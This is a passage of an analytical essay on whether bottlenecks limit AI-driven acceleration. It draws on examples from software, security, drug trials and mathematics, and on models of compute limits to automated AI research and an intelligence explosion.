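Demand also has to grow if the industry itself is to expand. Between the early 1780s and the late 1790s, the price of Harley's standard cloth fell by 37% while imports of raw cotton rose about fivefold, so people were buying far more cloth as it became cheaper. If they had wanted only a fixed amount, mechanical spinning would have put spinners out of work without increasing the output of cloth. The economy could then have gained only if those spinners had found other useful work.

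Each of these conditions can hold even if new constraints keep appearing. Some constraint always limits output, since otherwise output would be infinite, so we can't infer from a new constraint how much people gained from removing the last one. Even if weaving had still cost as much in the late 1820s as at its peak in the late 1790s, cloth would have been about two thirds cheaper than in the early 1780s. For gains to disappear entirely, either the next constraint must limit output at nearly the same level as the last, or the price of the newly scarce input must rise enough to absorb the whole saving.

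The Dominican Republic is an example at the scale of a whole country. After a currency crisis in the early 1990s, its government made only modest reforms, but it gave tourist resorts and export factories the security and special rules they needed. Tourism revenue rose from $0.7 billion in 1991 to $2.5 billion in 2000, and the economy grew by 4.8% a year during the 1990s, or about 60% in total. Banks also grew quickly, and the country's weak regulators could not control them. Hausmann and colleagues describe this weak regulation as the next binding constraint. In the banking crisis that followed, the government took on bank losses worth more than 20% of GDP and the currency lost over half its value, but the economy did not shrink.

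## What has happened where AI has sped up one step of the work?

When machines sped up spinning in the late 18th century, weaving absorbed about a fifth of the saving. AI has sped up single steps in software, computer security, drug development and mathematics, and the steps that follow have kept pace much better in some of these fields than in others.

Benjamin Jones's 2025 model of a laboratory with a fixed budget offers a way to predict how much a field will gain. The gain depends on the share of tasks AI can do, how well it does them, and how strong the bottlenecks between tasks are (σ). Progress speeds up by a factor of

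[ρ(1 − s) + λ^(σ−1) · s · (1 − ρ(1 − γ))/γ]^(−1/(1−σ)).

Here s is the machines' share of research spending, γ is the share of tasks they do today, λ is how many times better they become, and ρ is the fraction of people's current tasks that people still do afterward. The first term in the bracket comes from the tasks left to people, and better machines cannot shrink it. The second comes from the machines' tasks and shrinks toward zero as λ grows.

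The table applies the formula with Jones's usual values: σ = 0.5, a third of spending going to machines, and half of all tasks already automated. It assumes that machines have the same advantage over people in newly automated tasks as in the earlier ones.

| Human tasks that AI takes over | Machines as good as now | 10 times better | 100 times better | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
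| A quarter | 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4 |
| Half | 1.4 | 4.1 | 6.8 | 9 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 14 | 59 | 225 |
| All | 2.25 | 22.5 | 225 | Unlimited |

If machines take over a quarter of people's present tasks, the limit on progress rises from 2.25 to 4. If they take over 90%, it rises to 225. Improving the machines also matters far more once they do most of the work. Raising the improvement from tenfold to unlimited adds a third to the speed of progress in the first row, but multiplies it by 16 in the 90% row.

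Jones concludes that the breadth of AI's abilities matters more than exceptional ability at a few tasks. Millions of genius-level AIs would not speed up a field tenfold if more than half of its researchers' tasks needed a laboratory, a patient or anything else that software can't supply. The exact limits are much less certain. The limit of 225 falls to 48 at σ = 0.3 and rises to 3,375 at σ = 2/3, and the calculation assumes unlimited improvement in every research machine, including microscopes and particle accelerators.

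Jones also describes a "double bottleneck". Slow tasks hold back each research project, and slow fields then hold back the economy, because people need what all the fields produce. Suppose two groups of products each take half of all spending, σ between them is 0.5, and productivity in both grows by 1% a year. AI then makes research on one group ten times as fast, so productivity there grows by 10% a year. Overall growth rises to 5.5% at first, but workers and spending gradually move to the other group, and after 30 years growth has fallen to just under 3%. Similarly, a cure for cancer would leave people exposed to heart disease and dementia.

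Smaller accelerations would still be valuable. Jones points out that if productivity growth rose from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, a factor of only 1.44, living standards after 150 years would be about 47 times today's level instead of 15 times.

Jones is one of three lead authors of Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), which estimates the gains field by field. The study combines records of 207,000 research sessions with a survey and an economic model. If all researchers used today's AI wherever it helps, the same budget would produce 1.96 times as much research in computing, 2.02 times in statistics and 1.41 times in chemistry, according to a news report on the study, Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026). If AI could do every step that isn't physical, the gain would be 15 to 16 times in computing, mathematics and statistics, but only three to four times in biology, chemistry and materials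 science, where physical work takes about 40% of researchers' time.

Nobody has observed these gains. In a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서*, Park (2026) stresses that they come from scenarios and that language models produced most of the key measures behind them. The scenarios also leave out part of the cost of equipment and materials, so they probably overstate the gains more in chemistry than in statistics.

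Records of how scientists use Claude are firmer evidence, and they show that scientists use it mainly for some steps of their work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that gathering data takes 28.6% of research time but accounts for only 11.5% of sessions in the ordinary version of Claude. Writing takes 16% of research time and accounts for 32% of sessions, according to Park. Yet the scientists in Anthropic's survey ranked data gathering as the second most important step for their results, after coming up with ideas.

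### Code that waits for a reviewer

Software should be one of the easiest fields to speed up, because almost all of the work happens on a computer. An AI system can write a program, run it and correct it thousands of times without a physical test. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, contrasts software with drugs and chips, which need physical tests.

AI assistants helped developers write code faster. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analysed experiments in which Microsoft, Accenture and another large company gave an AI assistant to randomly chosen developers. Among 4,867 developers, those with the assistant completed about 26% more pull requests, with a standard error of 10 percentage points. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before it becomes part of the product. The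 number of completed pull requests does not measure how much useful software the developers delivered.

In *The AI Productivity Paradox* (2025), Faros AI, which sells tools for tracking engineering work, used records from more than 10,000 developers to study the later steps of software development. Developers on teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests but finished only 21% more tasks. Their pull requests were 154% larger on average, and reviews took 91% longer. Across whole companies, Faros AI found no significant link between AI use and faster or better delivery.

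Longer reviews can outweigh the time AI saves in writing code. Suppose a code change takes four days to write and one to review. If AI halves the writing time and reviews take 91% longer, the total falls from five days to 3.9, so the longer review absorbs a little under half of the saving. But if writing took one day and review took two, the same changes would lengthen the total from three days to 4.3. A company can therefore become slower overall by speeding up a step other than its bottleneck, because the extra work piles up at the bottleneck.

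This evidence is weaker than an experiment because teams that adopted AI early may have differed in other ways. Faros AI also has a commercial interest in showing that companies need to measure their bottlenecks. Both studies cover assistants much less capable than the agents of 2026, which can test and correct whole programs themselves. Those agents could lengthen the review queue by producing more code, or shorten it by reviewing code. Jones expects an AI's ability to check its own work to be critical wherever one mistake can ruin a product, because people would otherwise still have to do costly checks.

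### More flaws than fixes

In computer security, the backlog of unfinished work is visible in a public ledger that Anthropic keeps of the software flaws its AI has found. The security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026). About 4% of the total had a recorded fix.

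Some maintainers may have fixed flaws without the fixes appearing in the ledger, and others had little time to respond, but the gap is still large. A maintainer has to confirm that a flaw is real, change the code without breaking anything else and release a new version. Volunteers do this work for many widely used programs, and a sudden increase in reports doesn't increase the number of volunteers.

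Fixing can speed up too. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, published that month. This was more than in any earlier full year, and Microsoft credits language models for the volume. Microsoft controls its own code, pays the people who repair it and has a regular schedule for sending out updates, all of which a small volunteer project may lack. The October total could also include fixes that had piled up earlier.

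Customers then have to install the updates, and the number of fixes is a poor measure of how much safer they become. More than 100,000 software flaws had entered public records in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026). Attackers exploited only about 1.4% of them. If maintainers could tell in advance which flaws attackers would exploit, they could prevent most of the damage with a small fraction of the fixes.

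Unfixed software flaws are dangerous, unlike the unpainted parts in Goldratt's factory, which only take up space. Attackers can use AI to search the same programs, so finding flaws faster without fixing them faster might leave users worse off than before, whereas a strict bottleneck model would predict no change.

### Drug candidates and patients

Duraisamy notes in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* that working out the shape of one protein used to take an entire PhD, and that Google DeepMind's AlphaFold now predicts it in seconds. He also imagines AI designing promising drug candidates in hours. Jones, however, cites AlphaFold as a huge improvement in one task that does little on its own to speed up drug design. Hall found in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (September 2026) that drug discovery and experimental biology had not accelerated nearly as much as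 mathematics.

Trials in people take most of a decade. *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors* (2021), by the American industry group BIO, uses drug programmes from 2011 to 2020 to estimate the average length and success rate of each stage.

| Stage | Average length (years) | Share of drugs that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I (mainly safety) | 2.3 | 52% |
| Phase II (first real test of whether the drug works) | 3.6 | 29% |
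| Phase III (larger trials) | 3.3 | 58% |
| Regulator's review | 1.3 | 91% |
| All stages | 10.5 | 7.9% |

Cowen's example of a drug bottleneck was how quickly the US Food and Drug Administration approves new medicines. By these figures, an instant decision would cut the time from first trial to approval by only 12%. The agency has more influence than that, because it also decides how much evidence the trials must provide.

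At this pace, a drug that AI designed in 2022 would normally still be in trials, so the small number of AI-designed medicines on the market in 2026 is weak evidence about the quality of the designs. Trial results arrive sooner. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) found that 80–90% of molecules discovered with AI passed Phase I, well above the usual rate. About 40% passed Phase II, which the paper describes as similar to the historical average, though the sample was very small.

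The success rates at each stage of drug development multiply, as in Kremer's O-ring formula. If 85% of drugs passed Phase I and nothing else changed, about 13% of those entering trials would win approval, 63% more than before. But each approved drug would still require between six and seven Phase II trials, because the same fraction would fail in Phase II. If companies can't find the money or patients for more Phase II trials, safer molecules will not produce more medicines. Raising the Phase II success rate from 29% to 40% would yield 38% more medicines from the same number of Phase II trials, if Phase III could take the extra drugs.

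Phase II is hard to improve with structure prediction. A molecule may fit its target protein and still fail because blocking that protein does not cure the disease. Finding out whether it does usually requires experiments on living things, which remain difficult to automate. The Stanford biomedical data scientist James Zou told Hall that automated laboratories are mostly limited to some chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder. These laboratories can also be extremely expensive.

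AlphaFold depended on slow experiments. Duraisamy estimates that researchers spent perhaps 100,000 PhD-years producing the data used to train it. AI may not be able to speed up other steps in drug development as much until researchers have collected a similar body of data for them.

So the next constraint in drug development has barely eased. AI could still help by choosing targets more likely to matter or designing trials that need fewer patients. Either would speed up the output of new medicines much more than another improvement in predicting protein shapes.

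### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics doesn't require tests on patients or animals, and its experiments cost little. In November 2025 Duraisamy guessed that AI could address perhaps 90% of what holds back pure mathematics, which by Amdahl's law would let the field move ten times faster. He thought AI still had a long way to go.

Less than a year later, OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026). On 6 October it posted 722 manuscripts containing solutions or progress on 372 problems. A mathematician can spend weeks or months checking one difficult paper, so there were now far more proofs than the usual reviewers could handle. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error.

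Computers had already taken over part of the checking. A proof written in a language such as Lean is a program, and a computer can check that every step follows from earlier ones or from the basic rules. About 45% of OpenAI's papers came with such code, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). People still had to check the other papers, almost 400 of them.

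The mathematician Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the company's AI, Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. It was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets computers check proofs. A person reading one line a second without sleeping would need about 197 days to finish it. Lean's community certified the proof as correct the day after its release, following several independent checks described in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

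People still have to confirm that the formal statement at the top means what mathematicians think it means, but this usually takes far less time than reading the proof. Of the four fields, mathematics is therefore the one where AI produced the most dramatic gains and a machine could also do much of the next step. This is only one case, but it fits Jones's model.

The size of the gain in mathematics also depends on what counts as output. In September 2026, 25 Fields Medalists wrote in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that solving famous problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. By that standard, the bottleneck may now be the time people need to understand proofs. A greatly improved version of the Riemann proof appeared five days after the original, but at 76,000 lines it still takes a long time to read.

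In *Claude-shaped science*, the physicist Matthew Schwartz (2026) describes building a toolkit for exact calculations with Claude, which then found connections to ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. The connections were often correct but at first of little scientific interest. Schwartz had to work with specialists to steer the calculations towards questions that mattered to their fields, so the specialists' judgement became the scarce input once calculation was easy.

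### Hypotheses waiting for an experiment

A survey gives a broader view than the four fields, which are convenient examples. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 British and American scientists. On average, they reported that AI saved them almost seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research.

*The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports that about 44% of respondents said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Nearly a quarter said their constraint was physical experiments or data collection, and the share was closer to a third in the physical sciences and engineering.

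Scientists spend part of the time AI saves them checking its output. Codreanu told Hall that 89% of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of that time on checking, and 46% spend more than a quarter, which is more than an hour and 45 minutes for someone who saves seven hours. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, found a similar burden in records of how 1,819 academic scientists used ChatGPT. After about a third of requests, the scientists followed up to ask for clarification, checking or revision, more often when the work demanded more expertise.

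All the figures from the survey by Codreanu and colleagues are self-reports, and people can be badly wrong about how much time AI saves them. In a 2025 experiment by the research organisation METR, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. Today's tools are much better, but that doesn't make people better at estimating the time saved. The survey also recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted unusually heavy users of AI. The reported seven hours could therefore be far from the true figure. The answers about backlogs are somewhat more believable, because a scientist can see a list of untested ideas more easily than the hours AI has saved.

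When scientists think of hypotheses faster than they can test them, the backlog grows even if they make as many discoveries as before, and the longer list gives them more to choose from. Suppose a laboratory can test ten hypotheses a year and one in ten of its ideas is right. If it picks at random, it makes one discovery a year on average, whether the list has 20 ideas or 200. If AI helped it pick ideas that are twice as likely to be right, it would make two with the same equipment and staff.

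Codreanu is optimistic that AI can help rank hypotheses, but told Gamble that the study did not measure the quality of hypotheses. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) consider current tools strong at design, citing AlphaFold, and describe the tools' help with generating questions as subtler. About half of the surveyed scientists said that AI encouraged them to choose safer projects. A laboratory that used AI to pick hypotheses likely to be right might make more discoveries each year, but fewer important ones.

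## Can a shortage of computing power stop AI from speeding up AI research?

Aschenbrenner's argument for how AI could overcome the economists' bottlenecks starts with automating AI research, so it fails if that research has a severe bottleneck of its own. The most likely one is computing power. AI research requires thinking, which includes having ideas, writing code and interpreting results, but it also requires experiments, because researchers often can't tell whether a new training method works until they try it. Automated researchers could do the thinking, but experiments run on chips, and a laboratory can't add chips nearly as fast as it can copy a program.

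The hope of explosive progress rests on a feedback loop. Suppose AI can do all of a researcher's thinking, and its automated researchers find a way to run the same model on half the compute. The laboratory can then run twice as many of them on the same chips, and they can look for the next improvement. If the loop is strong enough to keep accelerating without new hardware, the result is a *software intelligence explosion*. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the loop as

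rate of improvement in A = θ · A^φ · F(K, L)^λ.

Here A is software quality, K is research compute, L is thinking, and θ is a constant. F combines K and L with an elasticity of substitution σ. The exponent λ is below one if researchers working at the same time duplicate some work. The exponent φ is below one if each further percentage improvement is harder to find than the last.

With automated researchers, L grows in proportion to A. If σ is above one, progress accelerates indefinitely whenever φ + λ is greater than one. If σ equals one, the condition is stricter, because λ is multiplied by the weight of thinking in F. If σ is below one, fixed compute caps F, and progress accelerates indefinitely only if φ alone is greater than one. Whitfill and Wu consider such a high φ implausible, because it would mean that a fixed team of human researchers could make progress accelerate indefinitely.

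### A ceiling of 32 times today's pace

The research group Epoch AI based this objection on Oberfield and Raval's estimate that the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and capital in manufacturing is about 0.7. It argued that, at this value, a software-driven acceleration would fade before efficiency had improved tenfold. Epoch AI acknowledged that nobody had a good estimate of σ for AI research itself.

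In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson reconstructs the argument and replies to it. He gives thinking and compute equal weight, holds compute fixed, and calculates how much faster software would improve with unlimited thinking. His calculation uses the earlier formula for a gain without reallocation, with s = 1/2. At σ = 5/6 (about 0.83), the exponent σ/(1 − σ) is 5, so software could improve at most 2⁵, or 32, times as fast as today. The table applies the same function to smaller increases in thinking.

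| Thinking, compared with today | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.7 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 3.7 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 4.5 | 10 | 32 |
| 100,000 times | 2.0 | 5.0 | 20 | 316 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 5 | 32 | Unlimited |

The ceiling limits the speed of progress, not how far it can go. At 32 times today's pace, a laboratory would make a year's worth of improvements in 11 days. But it could not sustain that pace with a fixed supply of chips, because ideas get harder to find and each new one takes more experiments.

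Aschenbrenner's scenario compresses a decade of progress into a year, so progress must average ten times the old pace. At σ = 0.7, no number of automated researchers could reach that pace. At σ = 0.83, reaching it would take about 1,000 times as much thinking as today.

The equal weights matter almost as much as σ. Davidson defends them by noting that laboratories pay the best researchers very high salaries and that those researchers keep asking for more compute, so neither input seems plentiful. But if a laboratory spent twice as much on research compute as on researchers, the natural weight for thinking would be one third, and the ceiling at σ = 0.83 would be 1.5⁵, or less than eight times today's pace.

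### Why Davidson expects compute to bind late

Davidson thinks σ for AI research most likely lies between 0.83 and 1, higher than most economists' estimates for other industries. One reason is that evidence from factories is a poor guide to AI research. The studies behind those estimates typically cover cases in which the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, whereas automation could multiply the amount of thinking by many thousands. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. In a survey, eight AI researchers estimated how much faster progress would be if everyone at a laboratory were as good as its best employee instead of its median one, and their median guess was six times. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but they do address the effect of better workers.

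Davidson also finds the implied ceilings too low. He considers a limit below ten times today's pace implausible and one below 30 times somewhat implausible. He bases this on thinking through what unlimited talent would make possible and on discussions with AI researchers. With unlimited talent, a lab could choose better experiments, run them at a smaller scale, stop failures early and make every layer of the software more efficient. A washing machine factory has far less scope for such improvements. The weakness of this argument is that Davidson chooses σ to fit the speeds he finds plausible, so his range is a judgement about AI research expressed as an elasticity. He accepts that a sceptic could simply insist on a low maximum speed.

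His most important reply is that laboratories need experiments rather than compute as such, and better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If a new algorithm halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, a laboratory can test twice as many such models on the same chips. In Whitfill and Wu's equation, A then effectively multiplies both K and L, so F grows in proportion to A too. The condition for an explosion becomes φ + λ > 1 whatever the value of σ, so compute is no longer a bottleneck.

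This works only if experiments on models of a fixed ability remain informative. A sceptic can answer that researchers learn what they need mainly from experiments close in size to the largest training runs, since some methods that help a small model do nothing for a big one. The number of these experiments a laboratory can run depends on the ratio of its research compute to the compute in its largest run, and more efficient algorithms don't change that ratio. A laboratory could get round this for a while by keeping its best model at the same level of ability and using the compute it saves for experiments, but it would have to delay training a stronger model.

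Davidson replies that algorithmic progress did not slow over the past decade, even though large experiments became scarcer because the biggest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute. This is evidence against a σ near zero, but weaker evidence against a σ of 0.7, because laboratories also hired many more researchers then, whose extra thinking could have made up for part of the shortage.

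He adds that AI could improve by several routes, such as better use of small experiments, better data or better tools built around an existing model, and that a shortage of compute would stop an explosion only if it blocked all of them. That is true, but the routes that need little compute would also have to be productive enough to sustain the acceleration on their own.

Even if there is a ceiling, Davidson does not expect it to matter early. With ten times as much thinking, the pace at σ = 0.83 is nearly the same as at σ = 1. He thinks the difference becomes large at roughly 100,000 times as much thinking. But in the table, the pace at 1,000 times is already only a third of what it would be at σ = 1, which suggests the difference becomes large sooner. That gap would matter to forecasters who want to know whether a change will take one year or three.

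Davidson is more cautious than the argument might suggest. He gives a 10–40% chance that software alone will raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in less than a year, an increase close to the one Aschenbrenner describes.

### What four laboratories bought

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ for AI research itself, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one laboratory in one year. As in the studies of factories, they inferred σ from prices, by looking at how much more compute per employee the laboratories used as compute became cheaper relative to wages.

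They calculated σ in two ways. It was 2.58 when the input was research compute, so compute and thinking looked like close substitutes. It fell to −0.10 when the input was the number of near-frontier experiments. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would make experiments and thinking perfect complements.

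A simplified example shows how the same facts can support both results. Suppose the price of compute falls by a factor of ten while wages stay the same, and a laboratory responds by using 100 times as much compute per researcher. Its use of compute has risen by a much larger factor than the price fell, which implies a σ of 2. But if the largest models also need 100 times as much compute as before, a near-frontier experiment now costs ten times as much, and the laboratory still runs the same number per researcher. It has not replaced experiments with researchers' work even though experiments became more expensive, which implies a σ of zero.

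The data can't show which of the two calculations is right because both depend on a guess about research compute. Whitfill and Wu used a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every laboratory in every year. In the second calculation, the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can run is its research compute divided by its training compute. Assuming a constant ratio therefore holds that number constant, although it is one of the two inputs whose variation they needed to observe. They warn that the resulting estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed.

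The first calculation uses better data, but it also has problems. If it described research correctly, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer, but it changed it completely. The estimate also fell to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu adjusted how they calculated the price of compute. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but a σ of 0.89 between compute and thinking is below 1, the threshold that matters for an explosion.

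Even perfect spending records would be hard to interpret, because laboratories decide how many people to hire and how many chips to rent at the same time and often for the same reasons. Whitfill and Wu hope to run randomised trials instead. A laboratory could, for example, give randomly chosen teams ten times the usual compute and measure how much more they discover. Only a few companies have enough chips to repeat such a test at the scale of their largest models, where the two calculations disagree.

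### A million researchers at once

Even with enough compute, an enormous research staff might be held back by the difficulty of working in parallel. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) observes that a second team that discovers the same algorithm adds nothing, unlike a second identical factory, which doubles output. Extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into different useful parts and then combine the results. Standard growth models allow for some duplication, but they still imply that enough researchers could make technology advance at any speed. Trammell, who heads economics research at Epoch AI, thinks this is wrong, since no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes.

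The speedup is limited partly because some steps must wait for others. If each round of research takes two weeks of thinking and a two-week training run, a laboratory completes 13 rounds a year. If the thinking were instant, it would complete 26. More chips would let the laboratory run more experiments in each round, but it would still have to see the results of one round before starting the next.

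A million automated researchers would also have to coordinate by choosing different plans, learning from one another's results and fitting their discoveries together. This should be easier for machines than for people, because copies of a model can share code and experiment records without years of training. But copies also tend to have the same blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

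In Trammell's model, whether these limits prevent an explosion depends on how quickly the tools for dividing and combining research improve. If the tools keep up with the number of automated researchers, the usual prediction holds. If they improve more slowly, but faster than technology in general, an explosion happens later. If they improve only fast enough to support steady growth, automating research raises the growth rate but doesn't keep it rising indefinitely.

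Nobody knows which of these is closest to the truth, but Trammell proposes a test that does not need a frontier laboratory. Researchers could give AI agent teams of different sizes the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model train more efficiently, and measure how far each team gets in a fixed time. They could then see how large a team can grow before additional agents mostly repeat work others have done, and whether better coordination tools raise that limit.

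### More automated researchers or more capable ones

The feedback loop at the start of this section assumes that AI can do a researcher's whole job. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) drops that assumption. In the model, capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much of that work it can do with a given amount of computing power. An intelligence explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI can do ever more work on the tasks it can handle, but the tasks left to people limit progress, as in Baumol's cost disease. Improving only capability lets AI take on more tasks, but the same computing power has to be spread over all of them.

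Tadepalli then estimates both from recent data. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year, while the number of research staff at leading laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold. Each doubling of research effort has therefore made AI roughly 2.1 times as efficient, just over the twofold gain needed to double research effort again. Tadepalli calls the ratio between the two growth rates the returns to research. The ratio here is 1.07, and progress accelerates when it is above one. The equivalent figure for capability is 3.45.

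The capability figure comes from METR's measurements of *time horizon*, the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes successfully half the time. Since 2023 the time horizon has doubled about every 131 days, and Tadepalli calculates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. Better software accounts for a little under half of the increase and larger training runs for the rest, so only part of this progress would continue if the number of chips stayed fixed.

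When Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of values from the plausible ranges, 49% of them led to an explosion. Tadepalli stresses that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges only span the published evidence. A firmer result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the draws. Published estimates also vary most for the rate of efficiency growth, by a factor of ten. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth led to an explosion, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth.

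This model counts only the compute that laboratories use to run automated researchers. Tadepalli deliberately leaves out the compute for experiments and for training new models, and so does not test Epoch AI's objection. Including that compute would make an explosion harder. Forethought notes that some algorithms work better when laboratories train larger models on more compute. If software progress would be half as fast without ever-larger training runs, the returns to research would also halve, from Tadepalli's 1.07 to about 0.5, which is far too low for an explosion.

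### Running out of human examples

AI systems also need data, and the leading laboratories have relied on rapidly growing amounts of it. In the same essay on data, Forethought argues that quantity is the least worrying data problem, because progress in software means reaching the same ability with less compute and data, and because researchers can use the same data in many experiments. Two other problems seem more serious.

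Much of the recent improvement in training data has come from human experts. OpenAI reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. Once AI is better than the best people at a task, people can't provide better demonstrations, so AI has to produce its own. It can do this by thinking about a problem for much longer than usual and then training on the answer. Fields where a computer can check the answers, such as programming, already provide training material beyond the level of human experts. But thinking for longer uses a lot of compute, so a shortage of data could make the shortage of compute worse.

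The other problem is that AI may poorly understand the new methods it invents. AI learned how today's models work from millions of articles, tutorials and programs that people wrote about them. No such material would exist for a replacement that AI had just invented, and a few write-ups would not be enough to teach an AI that needs many examples to learn.

Forethought expects both problems to slow research without stopping it from accelerating. For example, suppose three steps of progress would have taken 12, six and three months. If poor data makes each step 50% longer, they take 18, nine and four and a half months, and each is still half as long as the one before. This argument depends on the handicap staying the same. If the steps were instead lengthened by factors of 1.5, 3 and 6, each would take 18 months and research would not accelerate. Forethought gives reasons to expect a constant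 handicap, including that every new method starts without a library, but no measurements.

After such an explosion, a laboratory would still have little data on most jobs outside AI research. Forethought thinks the laboratory could collect enough in a few months, because its AI would by then have designed a learning method that needs no more examples than a person does. The same method can often learn very different tasks, as AlphaZero did with chess and Go. But both games have exact rules and a computer can play them millions of times, so they are weak evidence about work where practice is slow and mistakes have serious consequences.

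### Faster engineers and faster progress

AI has already made many individual research tasks faster, but that doesn't necessarily make AI itself improve faster. Consider a project with two months of coding, one month of deciding what to try and three months of waiting for experiments. If engineers write code ten times as fast, the project takes 4.2 months instead of six, a speed-up of only 1.4 times. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) calls the engineers' speed-up "coding uplift" and uses it to forecast when AI will replace human programmers. In this example, coding uplift would overstate the speed-up of the whole project by a factor of seven.

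AI is improving rapidly at individual tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues tested publicly available models for METR on work relevant to AI research. They added tasks that take people far longer than METR's original ones, and found that some abilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

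Models do worse at work that requires judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Deciding which questions are worth an experiment is also the kind of thinking that could save the most compute, so this weakness matters more to the compute objection than another coding success would.

Overall progress is harder to measure, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closest. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal records. They used Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores on many tests of AI ability. Index scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic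 Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR is also confident that the change did not come from Anthropic expanding its training compute more quickly than before.

The size of the effect is still uncertain. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Most of the tests have clear right answers, and AI is strongest on tasks of that kind. Anthropic also removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders cannot check how METR weighed it.

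The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, concludes from these figures that AI is making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) emphasises that this is a much bigger change than making employees 1.7 times as productive. In Davidson's formula, with equal weights and σ between 0.7 and 1, researchers who get 1.7 times as much thinking done would make progress only about 1.3 times as fast. To reach 1.7 with the same compute, a laboratory would need roughly three times as much thinking, or nearly six times as much if σ were 0.5.

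An acceleration of this size is hard to reconcile with the most pessimistic versions of the compute objection. At σ = 0.3, a common estimate for capital and labour, unlimited thinking could speed up software progress by only 35%. At σ = 0.5 it could at most double the pace, and software may already be improving faster than that. Models improve partly because training runs get bigger, and that part has not sped up. If it provided half of the earlier progress, software must now be improving about 2.4 times as fast as before for overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast. However, a speed-up of 1.1, the bottom of METR's range, would fit even σ = 0.3.

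Davidson (2026) similarly concludes in *Updates from METR report* that a rough doubling of the pace through extra thinking rules out the strong bottlenecks that some economists expect, but is little evidence about whether a limit binds later. In the table, σ = 0.7 and σ = 1 give similar results until thinking has grown more than tenfold, so one would see a doubling in either case. Davidson has become much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that an explosion will follow.

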